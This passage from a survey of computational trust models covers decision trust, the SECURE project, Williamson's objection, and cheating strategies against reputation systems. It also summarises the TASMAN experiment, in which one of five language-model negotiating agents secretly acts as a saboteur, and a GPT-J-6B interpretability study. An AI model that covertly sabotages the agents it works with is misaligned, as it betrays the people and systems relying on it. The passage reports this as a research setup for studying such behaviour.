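With λ = 1, the exponent in the delivery case is 3. At a probability of 0.775, A would stake up to 47% of its capital, so it could accept the job with a capital of about 645. At 0.825, it would stake up to 56%, so a capital of about 535 would be enough.

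Jøsang and Lo Presti offer the formula only as an illustration, and it would be a poor rule for an actual agent. Whenever p is above zero, so is the share, so a rich enough agent will accept bets that lose money on average. With λ = 1 and a capital of 3,000, A would accept the delivery job at any probability above 0.46, although the job loses money on average below 0.75. Raising λ to 3 raises the cut-off to 0.77, but for an agent with a capital of 30,000 it would be only 0.60.

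The Kelly criterion, a rule from gambling theory, avoids this problem. When a failure loses the whole stake, the share to stake is p − (1 − p) ÷ g. In the delivery case, this share is zero at the break-even probability of 0.75, 10% at 0.775 and 30% at 0.825.

Jøsang and Lo Presti use the surface to turn decision trust into a number. They find the cut-off probability c at which the agent would just accept the transaction, then calculate

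decision trust = (p − c) ÷ (1 − c) if p is above c

decision trust = (p − c) ÷ c if p is below c

The result is −1 if failure is certain, 0 at the cut-off and 1 if success is certain. With the break-even probability of 0.75 as the cut-off, A's decision trust in B is 0.10 at a probability of 0.775 and 0.30 at 0.825. These values match the Kelly shares because the two formulas are equivalent above this cut-off.

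The scale resembles Marsh's, but zero clearly means that A is undecided about this transaction. The value depends on both the transaction and the trustee. With the same opinion of B, a probability of 0.775, A's decision trust in B would be 0.55 for a job with a cut-off of 0.50. In the later tutorial chapter, Jøsang writes that a yes-or-no decision is the most natural measure of decision trust.

If decision trust is negative, A can change the terms instead of refusing. Jøsang and Lo Presti cite Povey's proposal that the agent add countermeasures, defer the risk or look for better evidence. For example, B could leave a deposit of 100 that A keeps if the delivery fails. A's possible loss is then 200 and the threshold probability is 0.67, so at a probability of 0.75 the job has an expected value of 25. By Nickel and Vaesen's account, such protection reduces A's need to trust B without increasing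 its trust.

### The SECURE project

The European research project SECURE built risk into the design of a trust system. Wagealla, Carbone and colleagues, in *A Formal Model for Trust Lifecycle Management*, describe an agent that receives a request from another agent and has to decide whether to grant it. The process has five steps:

1. The agent looks up its trust in the requester, which is an interval such as "low to medium". A higher interval means more trust, and a narrower one means less uncertainty.
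2. For each possible outcome, the agent has a family of curves that show how likely different costs and benefits are. The trust value selects one curve from each family.
3. The agent combines the selected curves and applies its security policy. It can grant the request, refuse it or ask for more information.
4. After the interaction, the agent works out which trust value would have selected the curves that best predicted the actual costs and benefits.
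5. It moves its old trust value towards this new one. The move is larger if the new evidence is strong and smaller if the old opinion was.

Trust therefore affects the assessment of risk before the interaction, and the outcome affects trust afterwards, so the dependence is not circular. Because the agent compares costs, it can also learn from outcomes between success and failure. If A has high trust in B but B's late delivery costs A 100, a cost more typical of a trustee with medium trust, A's trust in B moves towards medium.

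A gets this feedback only if it takes the risk of delegating to B. If it trusts B too much, it will delegate and learn from the failures, but if it trusts B too little, it will refuse and may never discover its mistake. The design also uses recommendations from other agents, which can help, but this version does not discount them according to their source.

A later SECURE model replaced the curves with expected utility. In *Risk Models for Trust-Based Access Control (TBAC)*, Dimmock, Bacon and colleagues report that the earlier risk model had weaknesses in practice. In the new model, the agent lists its possible actions and the possible states of the world, uses trust to estimate the probability of each state, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. It breaks a tie by choosing the action whose utility varies least, so in the delivery case an agent with a probability of 0.75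 would refuse, because refusing has a certain result.

Dimmock and colleagues tested the model on spam filtering, where users tell one another which emails are spam. Marking a spam email has a utility of 1, marking a genuine email −E, and letting any email through 0. The filter should therefore mark an email if the probability that it is spam is above E ÷ (1 + E). This is the break-even rule with a gain of 1 and a loss of E, so an E of 3 gives the same threshold as the delivery case. In simulations, the system quickly identified and ignored attackers who acted alone, so an attacker's best strategy was to coordinate with others.

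The owner of an agent can also require a minimum amount of information before the agent takes any action. If the agent has less, it tries another action or falls back on a default. This is sensible for irreversible decisions, but an agent that refuses to deal with strangers for lack of evidence will never collect any evidence of its own. A small trial job would be a better default than a refusal.

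### Williamson's objection

The break-even rule needs a probability, a gain and a loss, but it does not mention trust. Williamson (1993), in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*, concluded that economists do not need the word. The argument has two premises:

1. Trust, as many social scientists define it, is the subjective probability that someone uses when deciding whether to take a risk on another person.
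2. An analysis of the risk already includes that probability.

Talk of trust therefore adds nothing to the analysis. Williamson added that it can mislead by suggesting that something other than calculation is involved.

Cohen (2014), in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, explains the argument with a case that Williamson took from the sociologist James Coleman. A Norwegian shipowner telephoned a London merchant bank to borrow money for repairs at an Amsterdam shipyard, and a manager lent £200,000 without a contract. Coleman called this trust but explained it as a bet. In his account, a rational person trusts if the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing exceeds the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. This is the break-even rule expressed as odds. Williamson replied that the bank knew the shipowner well and hoped for future business,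 so calculation explains the loan without any mention of trust.

Cohen argues that the objection applies however the trustor arrives at the probability. A banker who relied on a gut feeling would still be making a bet. The objection also applies to definitions of trust as a willingness to take a risk because of what one expects from another person. Decision trust is a willingness of this kind, and Jøsang and Lo Presti calculate it from a probability, the payoffs and an attitude to risk, so the objection applies to it as much as to reliability trust.

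Castelfranchi and Falcone accept that the conclusion follows but deny the first premise. For them, trust consists of the beliefs about ability, intention and circumstances from which an agent derives the probability. They argue that economists can represent promises and norms only as incentives, and cannot represent training or self-confidence at all. But an economist can easily include the effect of training on the probability of success. Their reply does show that A needs beliefs about B to justify its estimate and to know how B could improve, but not that A still needs those beliefs when it has the estimate and must decide about one job. Their claim that an agent might treat equal risks differently depending on their cause would show this, but they do not support this claim.

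Jøsang challenges the second premise by replying that trust systems supply the evidence behind the probability. A risk analysis includes a probability, but someone has to find its value. According to Cohen, Williamson's definition of calculativeness assumes that the parties already know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Dimmock and colleagues use a distinction from economics, where a situation involves risk if the odds are known and uncertainty if they are not. In these terms, a trust model turns uncertainty into risk. In the delivery case, most of the work went into estimating B's reliability, and calculating the bar of 0.75 took only one division.

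Nickel and Vaesen give an example of how evidence about a trustee can replace a direct analysis of risk. Someone who hires a dredging company could estimate the environmental hazards of the job, or could instead consider the company's reputation, the regulators that oversee it and its interest in future business. Such evidence is useful when the client lacks the data to estimate the hazards.

Jøsang's reply is a good defence of trust models but not of the word "trust", because a designer could call them models of reliability without changing the calculations.

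Cohen defends the word "trust" by giving it a different meaning. A trusts B if it relies on B's commitment to do the job. If A relies only on the job being profitable for B, it is making a bet. An observer might not be able to tell the two apart, since in both cases A deals with B without a contract. A may have calculated reasons for relying on the commitment, but insofar as it relies on penalties or a contract, it does not trust B. This definition avoids the objection because trust is no longer a probability. It is less clear that the definition would change an agent's decisions, because if B keeps its promises more often than it completes other jobs, A can treat a promise as evidence and raise its estimate of p.

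### Language models that know whom to trust

A good estimate of other agents' trustworthiness is of little use to an agent that does not know how to act on it. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* tested this with its TASMAN framework, in which five language-model agents, one of them a secret saboteur, negotiate repeatedly.

In each game, the agents had to agree on five issues with four options each. Every agent had private scores for the options and a minimum total it should accept. They took turns proposing complete deals, and a deal passed if at least four of the five agents supported it, including the proposer. If no deal passed within 15 rounds, the game ended without agreement. Each group played 20 games with different scores, and the agents carried over only their trust values between games. The researchers ran ten such series for every condition. Every game had at least one deal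 that met the minimum of all four honest agents, who could pass it without the saboteur.

The agents formed their trust values by reporting counts of good and bad behaviour for the Beta formula, scoring one another on five fixed measures, or using their own criteria. Some agents received only the resulting values, while others also received guidance on using them when proposing and voting.

The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, because the other models either reached agreement almost every time or often accepted deals below their minimum. The honest agents quickly learned whom to distrust. In groups with two hard bargainers, which are honest agents that hold out for more than their minimum, the honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest trust value in 82.5% to 100% of cases by the fifth game, depending on the model and method. The next table shows how often the groups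 reached agreement.

| Trust values | Guidance | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one hard bargainer | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | 41.5% | 45.5% | 47.0% | 36.5% |
| always 0.5 | yes | 36.5% | 49.0% | 41.5% | 31.0% |
| random | yes | 46.5% | 55.5% | 46.5% | 33.5% |
| Beta formula | no | 45.5% | 35.5% | 53.0% | 45.0% |
| Beta formula | yes | 50.5% | 68.5% | 50.5% | 46.0% |
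| own criteria | no | 46.5% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 48.5% |
| own criteria | yes | 53.5% | 68.5% | 47.0% | 52.5% |

Trust values did not significantly increase agreement for either model without guidance. With guidance, Grok's agreement rate was 9 to 23 percentage points higher than without trust values. Guidance made little difference to Gemini, but when agents used their own criteria, Gemini's identified the saboteur more reliably than Grok's.

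Agents with guidance might have done better because they also formed better trust values. To check this, the researchers gave Grok agents the guidance along with trust values formed by unguided agents. In groups with one hard bargainer, agreement under the Beta formula rose from 35.5% to 66.0%, so most of the improvement came from how the agents used the values. The 30.5-point increase is partly due to a low starting point, which was below the 45.5% agreement rate of agents without any trust values. With two hard bargainers, the same test gave increases of only 3.5 to 8 points, which could be due to chance.

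Guidance was not enough without informative trust values. When every value was fixed at 0.5, agreement fell below the rate without trust in three of the four settings. Random values did not significantly change agreement.

The agents' reasoning shows why accurate trust often failed to help. If the saboteur votes against a deal, a single honest agent can block it. Hard bargainers, hoping for a better offer later, sometimes rejected acceptable deals from proposers they trusted. Other honest agents expected the saboteur to vote no and treated the deal as lost, although their own votes could have passed it.

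The voters' problem also differed from A's in the delivery case. A's result depends on whether B performs, so A's trust in B goes directly into the break-even rule. A voter in these games knew exactly what a deal would be worth to it if the deal passed, and that value did not depend on who proposed it. Trust could help the voter predict other votes and later offers, but the voter still had to work out whether holding out was worth the risk of ending with no deal.

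## The model families compared

Each family of models gives A a different kind of answer in the delivery case. The table compares five families.

| | Scaled numbers | Probabilities with evidence | Logics of testimony | Cognitive models | Risk-based decision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What A trusts | an agent, in general or in a situation | an agent to do one kind of job | a source on a particular statement | an agent to bring about one of A's goals | an agent in one transaction |
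| Form of the value | a number, usually from −1 to 1 | a probability, with counts, an opinion or a certainty | yes or no, sometimes grades | a set of beliefs, sometimes multiplied into one number | a decision, or a willingness from −1 to 1 |
| Inputs | utility, importance, risk and competence, or ratings of past deals | good and bad outcomes, including reported ones | messages, and beliefs about the source | beliefs about ability, intention and circumstances | a probability, a gain, a loss and the value of refusing |
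| Ignorance | often zero, which has other meanings too | a wide curve or high uncertainty | A believes neither the statement nor its opposite | a missing or weak belief | no measure, but A can require a minimum of evidence |
| Intention | no separate place | hidden in the success rate | sincerity only | a separate belief | hidden in the probability |
| Risk | raises Marsh's threshold | absent | absent | an optional limit on damage | sets the required probability |
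| Learning | A adjusts the value after each deal | A adds each outcome to its counts | A revises its beliefs or stops trusting a source | A revises its beliefs about causes | A updates the probability or the expected costs |
| Delivery case | delegate if trust exceeds the threshold, but A has to invent the inputs | success has a probability of 0.75, or about 0.78 to 0.83 with C's report | accept C's report only if C is sincere and competent | find out why B failed twice, then choose a remedy | delegate above 0.75, so C's report tips the balance |

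Only the models in the first and last columns produce a decision about the job. The others produce an estimate, a judgment of C's report or a diagnosis of B's failures, and A still has to decide what to do with it. Some models belong in two columns, such as the logic of Huang and colleagues, which assigns probabilities to intentions.

### How surveys divide the field

Ramchurn and colleagues group models for individual agents by where an agent gets its knowledge. An agent can learn from repeated encounters, collect reports from others, or reason about another agent's motives. The Beta model belongs to the first group if A counts only its own jobs, and to the second if A also counts the jobs C reports.

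*A Classification of Trust Systems* (Ries, Kangasharju and Mühlhäuser, 2006) classifies models by whether their trust values are ratings, rankings, probabilities, beliefs or fuzzy values. A fuzzy value can belong partly to two labels, such as "good" and "very good". The paper counts Marsh's value as a rating and ReGreT's as fuzzy. It lists the count form of subjective logic as a probability and the opinion form as a belief, although the two forms contain the same information.

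*A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (Song and Barber, 2026) sorts models into ten categories by algorithm. It groups subjective logic with fuzzy logic and puts Bayesian models in a different category. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), an earlier survey by Jøsang and colleagues has six classes: summation, Bayesian, discrete, belief, fuzzy and flow models.

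*Support + Belief = Decision Trust* has only three classes: reputation, cognitive and policy-based models. In policy-based models, an agent earns trust by meeting formal requirements such as registration, but the customer of a registered vendor has to trust whoever wrote the policy. Reputation models have no reviews to use for new vendors, and people can fake reviews, as they did in 2017 when a restaurant that served fake food became London's top restaurant on Tripadvisor. Cognitive models need information about an agent's mind that may be unavailable. The paper counts models based on disposition, utility and importance as cognitive. Marsh's formula uses these three factors, but Sabater and Sierra had classed it as numerical in a 2005 survey.

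*Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems* (Pinyol and Sabater-Mir, 2011) compares three schemes for classifying models. Sabater and Sierra separate numerical from cognitive models and also record their sources of information. Balke and colleagues follow a model through five stages, from recording a deal to adapting the agent's strategy. They call a model a trust model only if it ignores other agents' reports, a distinction that Pinyol and Sabater-Mir consider very questionable. The European project eRep classifies models by whether an agent or an outside agency does the evaluating.

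The first two schemes also record whether a model expects other agents to lie in their reports. They disagree about four models.

| Model | Sabater and Sierra's scheme | Balke and colleagues' scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Abdul-Rahman and Hailes | expects lies | expects honesty |
| Schillo and colleagues | expects bias but no lies | expects lies |
| Histos | expects honesty | expects lies |
| Yu and Singh | expects honesty | expects lies |

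Differences in naming usually do little harm, but this one could mislead a designer who needs protection against lying agents. The designer would have to read the original papers.

### Cheating after a good record

Suppose B has done 98 small jobs well for A, and A now considers it for the delivery job. The Beta model gives a probability of 0.99 that B will do the job well, so delegating seems to be worth 96 on average. B takes the job and cheats. A loses 300, but its estimate falls only to 0.98. If A kept offering B such jobs and B kept cheating, B would have to cheat 32 times, and A would lose 9,600 in total, before A's estimate fell to 0.75.

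Forgetting helps A stop sooner: with a forgetting factor of 0.9, it would lose three jobs instead of 32. A could also weight evidence by value. If each small job has a hundredth of the value of the delivery job, the 98 successes count as 0.98 of a success, A's estimate is 0.66, and it refuses. But B would still pass A's threshold after just over 200 small jobs, so weighting makes the deception take longer without preventing it.

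In a cognitive model, A could represent the danger as doubt about B's intention. The small jobs would not raise that doubt, because honest agents and patient cheats both do them well, so A needs to know something about B's motives, such as what B would gain by cheating. Suppose A estimates from the records that B will succeed with probability 0.775, but sees a 10% chance that the size of the job will tempt B to cheat. The probability of success is then about 0.70, and A loses 21 on average by delegating.

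In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) tested whether sellers could profit from such weaknesses. Their simulated market had 100 buyers, 250 honest sellers, 250 sellers that cheated at random half the time, and 250 that followed a particular strategy. Buyers paid at once, found out 14 days later whether the seller had cheated, and always told one another the truth.

The comparison covers five trust models. In Tran and Cohen's model, buyers learn only from their own purchases. The Beta model, Yu and Singh's model and TRAVOS also use reports from other buyers. In Basic Trunits, a seller must put up trust units in proportion to the value of each sale and loses them if it cheats.

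The strategies were:

- **Value imbalance:** be honest on small sales and cheat on large ones.
- **Reputation lag:** be honest for 45 days, cheat for 15 while the bad news is still on its way, then open a new account.
- **Re-entry:** always cheat, and keep replacing the account.
- **Proliferation:** offer the same goods through many accounts, which wins sales even without cheating.
- **Combination:** run all of these except proliferation at once, from separate accounts.

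The next table shows these sellers' average profit over the second half of a 1,000-day run, as a percentage of an honest seller's profit.

| Strategy | Tran and Cohen | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random cheating | 122% | 63% | 58% | 82% | 0% |
| value imbalance | 146% | 126% | 225% | 200% | 35% |
| reputation lag | 139% | 59% | 74% | 270% | 101% |
| re-entry | 5,573% | 229% | 310% | 263% | 292% |
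| proliferation | 332% | 307% | 318% | 492% | 521% |
| combination | 6,765% | 288% | 613% | 723% | 578% |

Four of the five models made random cheating unprofitable, which is what designers usually test. None withstood re-entry, proliferation or the combined attack. A seller using the combined attack does not need to know which trust model the buyers use, because accounts with unsuccessful strategies make few sales.

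Basic Trunits resisted value imbalance because it ties both the stake and the penalty to the value of the sale. TRAVOS did worse than the Beta model, and Kerr and Cohen suggest two reasons. TRAVOS buyers discount reports until the reporter has proved reliable, which slows them down without any benefit when everyone is honest. Once they have enough experience with a seller, they also stop using others' reports and miss warnings that the seller has begun to cheat.

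These profits depend partly on the assumption that honest sellers kept a quarter of the price and cheats kept all of it, so one dishonest sale earned as much as four honest ones of the same value. The figures imply that about 19% of the value-imbalance sellers' sales by value in the Beta market were dishonest. If honest sellers had kept half the price and sales had stayed the same, these cheats would have earned about 95% as much as honest sellers. Against TRAVOS, they would still have earned about 1.8 times as much. Kerr and Cohen also chose the strategies' settings arbitrarily, so a strategy that failed might succeed with better settings.

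Salehi-Abari and White (2010), in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, studied a cheat that repairs its record after each offence. In the Beta model, an agent needs T ÷ (1 − T) successes to return to a probability T after a failure. This is 4 successes for a probability of 0.8 and 19 for 0.95, however often the agent has cheated before. They proved that such a cheat can also exploit ReGreT, FIRE and an early model by Yu and Singh indefinitely, although it has to know the settings of the last two.

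By their definition, a cheat exploits A if it keeps its trusted status, even if A loses no money. Suppose A delegates only when its trust in B is above 0.75, and every job has the stakes of the delivery case, a gain of 100 or a loss of 300. B then needs more than three successes for each failure to stay trusted, so A's gains more than cover its losses. A loses money if its threshold is too low for the stakes, or if B can save its cheating for the larger jobs.

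Salehi-Abari and White defend a different updating rule, AER. After every failure, later successes raise trust by less and later failures lower it by more. With initial weights of 0.1 for a success and 0.2 for a failure, and a penalty that grows at a rate of 0.1, a cheating agent needs 4 successes to recover from its first failure, 8 from its second, 15 from its third and 30 from its fourth. They prove that the number of successes needed keeps rising, so no fixed cycle of cheating works forever.

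The rule treats honest failures in the same way. An agent that succeeds in four out of five jobs, as B did for A, would typically recover from its first failure but not from later ones. AER also does not factor in the value of a job, and a cheat can escape the growing penalties by opening a new account.

*Rational Trust Modeling* (Nojoumian, 2017) makes trust depend on how long an agent has been in the market, so a cheat that returns under another name loses the benefit of its age. But in the paper's example, older agents also receive a smaller penalty for the same offence, which favours a cheat with a long record of good behaviour.

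Some agents do not need a good reputation after they cheat. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) describes a simulation in which some participants behaved well for 500,000 transactions and badly for the next 500,000. They eventually lost the advantage of their good record, but a cheating agent may have profited by then. In the extreme case, which *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (2013) lists among the remaining problems of Trunits, an agent cheats on one large transaction and leaves at once. No updating rule can punish an agent that has left, so the trusting agent can only limit how much it stakes on any one agent.

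### Good work and honest reports

If A uses C's record on jobs to decide how much to trust C's reports, it may give B a job that it would otherwise refuse. Suppose C has made 48 deliveries for A without a failure. If A used this record to discount C's report on B, A's belief in C would be 0.96 instead of 0.6. Under the standard discounting rule, A's estimate for B would rise from 0.775 to 0.83. With a gain of 80 instead of 100, the threshold for giving B the job is 0.79, so using C's delivery record would change A's decision.

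C's relationship with B matters too, because C could deliver perfectly and still have a reason to praise its business partner. Ries and colleagues describe a rule in ReGreT that sharply lowers trust in what one agent says about another if the two cooperate closely.

An agent can avoid false reports by not using reports. The agents in *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) exchange no recommendations, so nobody can spread false praise or blame that way. Without reports, however, A would also lose C's evidence from 20 jobs and return to 0.75, where it is indifferent between delegating and refusing. Honest reports don't guarantee good performance either, since the cheats in Kerr and Cohen's market prospered although every buyer told the truth.

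### Counting risk twice

In Marsh's formalism, a possible loss can lower utility, which lowers situational trust, and can increase risk, which raises the threshold. If the possible loss in the earlier example grew, A could lower utility from 0.8 to 0.5, raise risk from 0.5 to 0.7, or do both.

| Change | Situational trust | Threshold | A's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| higher risk only | 0.30 | 0.23 | cooperate |
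| lower utility only | 0.19 | 0.16 | cooperate |
| both | 0.19 | 0.23 | refuse |

A refuses only when it counts the same loss twice.

A model based on probabilities can also count the stakes twice. Suppose B has 80 successes in 100 jobs, and A uses the lower end of the Wilson interval, 0.71, because the stakes are high. A then compares this with the break-even probability of 0.75, which is high because of the same stakes, and refuses a job worth about 18 on average. At the same success rate, B would need a record of about 290 jobs to be accepted. A may have good reasons to be cautious, but it should apply its caution to either the estimate or the threshold, so that the amount of caution is clear.

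If the stakes also give B a stronger motive to cheat, A should use a lower probability as well as the higher threshold, because the two adjustments represent different facts.

In the SECURE design, the agent uses trust to select the likely costs and applies its thresholds to the resulting risk in separate steps. Ries and colleagues describe an electronic purse in which the agent pays if the risk is below a lower threshold, declines if it is above a higher one, and asks the user if it is in between.

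### What a single number loses

Suppose C sends A only its expected value for B, 0.75. Very different records could produce this value. The last column shows what A's estimate would be if A knew C's record and added it at face value to its own eight successes and two failures.

| C's record of B | C's opinion (b, d, u) | Number C sends | A's estimate with the full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| no jobs, base rate of 0.75 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.75 | 0.750 |
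| 2 good | (0.50, 0, 0.50) | 0.75 | 0.786 |
| 8 good, 2 bad | (0.67, 0.17, 0.17) | 0.75 | 0.773 |
| 74 good, 24 bad | (0.74, 0.24, 0.02) | 0.75 | 0.755 |

In the first case, C has no evidence, and its number is only an assumption about agents in general. In the last case, C has almost ten times as much evidence as A. A cannot tell these cases apart, so it does not know how much weight to give C's number. If C sent the whole opinion with its base rate, A could recover the counts, provided both agents used the same mapping between evidence and opinions.

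Even exact counts can mislead if agents have different standards. In *Trust Alignment* (2011), two buyers disagree about the sale of the same bicycle because one cares more about late delivery.

Abdul-Rahman and Hailes tried to correct for such differences. As Ries and colleagues explain, their model compares the labels that two agents give the same trustee and uses the difference to adjust later recommendations. This works if the difference stays the same across trustees, but it may vary. In the earlier example, A rated a late job −1 and C rated it 0, so A's average for the trustee was 0.6 and C's was 0.8. A would learn to subtract 0.2 from C's recommendations. For a trustee with five punctual jobs and five late ones, C's average is 0.5, which A adjusts to 0.3, although A's own average for the same jobs would be 0.

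If C had reported five punctual jobs and five late ones, A could have applied its own standards. In *A Formalization of Trust Alignment*, Koster, Sabater-Mir and Schorlemmer argue that agents need to describe the interactions behind their evaluations, because a shared vocabulary for trust is not enough. The drawback is that an agent has to send more information and may reveal private details of its business.

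According to *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026), existing models still assume that all agents run on similar platforms with access to the same trust information, and none offers a standard way to query trust across vendors. A standard format would let agent A read agent C's trust value, but A would still need to know how C calculated it.

### Attempts to join the families

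In the thesis *A Logical Language for Computational Trust*, Tagliaferri (2019) warns that different definitions of trust can lead to incompatible systems. Tagliaferri develops a logical language for trust and proves theorems that connect it to subjective logic and Dempster–Shafer theory. In *From belief to trust*, Tagliaferri and Aldini (2022) present a logic in which the amount of trust depends on belief. They also prove that certain questions about the logic's formulas are decidable, meaning that a program can always answer them. Aldini, Curzi and colleagues (2024) extend this work to include probability, evidence and context in *A probabilistic modal logic for context-aware trust based on evidence*.

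These logics address a gap, because A needs both rules for combining statements and degrees that it can compare with a threshold. But the contributions Tagliaferri lists are conceptual analyses and proofs, which do not show that an agent using these logics would choose better partners. The language in the thesis also describes a single agent, so it can connect two ways of writing down A's trust but does not make C's standards the same as A's.

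*Support + Belief = Decision Trust* combines the inputs that the model families use instead of the trust values they compute. In its logic, a vendor's registration, ratings and intentions can each give a customer a reason to trust that the vendor is reliable. In the delivery case, A could treat B's record and B's motives as separate reasons for trust. However, the logic does not assign a degree to the resulting trust, so A cannot compare it with the required probability of 0.75.

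Other work connects trust values to decisions. Pinyol, Sabater-Mir and colleagues, in *Reputation-Based Decisions for Logic-Based Cognitive Agents*, feed reputation values into an agent that reasons with beliefs, desires and intentions. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025) combines trust with game theory, which predicts what agents will do from what they stand to gain. This approach most directly addresses the problem of an agent that cheats after building a good record, because it models the agent's motive. A would still have to find out B's payoffs, which B has reason to hide if it plans to cheat.

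### Trust inside a language model

The designers of these models choose a concept of trust, whereas a language model learns one from text. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026) asked which theory of trust a language model's concept most resembles. They examined GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021 with about six billion parameters, because they could read its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

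One study used GPT-4o to write 100 one-line stories in which a software engineer called Katherine trusts her colleague Alice, and 100 that show the opposite. It ran the stories through GPT-J-6B, averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the model's internal space that represents trust. The study did the same for concepts such as competence and willingness, and measured how closely each direction matched the one for trust using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.

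They set the threshold for a strong match at a similarity of 0.6 after comparing 60 directions for general attitudes and emotions with one another. About a fifth of the pairs were above it.

The comparison covered the theories of Marsh and of Castelfranchi and Falcone, along with three theories from research on organizations. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. McAllister distinguishes trust based on evidence from trust based on emotional bonds, and McKnight and colleagues explain trust between people who have just met.

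| Theory | Concepts compared | Average similarity to trust | Concepts above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi and Falcone | 10 | 0.73 | 8 |
| Marsh | 9 | 0.70 | 7 |
| McAllister | 5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| McKnight | 6 | 0.66 | 5 |
| Mayer | 9 | 0.45 | 5 |

Debnath and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of trust is closest to Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory. The ranking is fragile because it depends on which words represent each theory. Dependency, which appears in three of the word lists, has a similarity of only 0.18. Without it, McAllister's theory and Castelfranchi and Falcone's would tie at 0.79. Without benevolence, which has a similarity of −0.14, McKnight's would lead with 0.83. Counting the concepts above the threshold favours theories with long lists, but McKnight's theory has the highest share, with five out of six.

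Most of the high-scoring concepts, such as confidence (0.92) and competence (0.85), appear in several theories. Dependence, which distinguishes Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory of trust from a simple good opinion of someone, scores low. Mayer's theory comes last mainly because of risk, which scores −0.85. The stories for risk show Katherine willing or unwilling to take a risk to help Alice. Surprisingly, this willingness comes out as almost the opposite of trusting her. GPT-J-6B may represent risk differently from Mayer, as Debnath and colleagues suggest, but the wording of the stories could also explain the score.

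The study therefore supports only the conclusion that, in GPT-J-6B and with these stories, the direction for trust lies close to those for confidence, competence and willingness. GPT-J-6B is far smaller and older than the models that run agents in 2026, and Debnath and colleagues acknowledge that testing a single model is a limitation. They also did not test whether GPT-J-6B uses this direction when it chooses whom to rely on. A model could represent trust as close to competence and still assign the delivery job to an incompetent agent.
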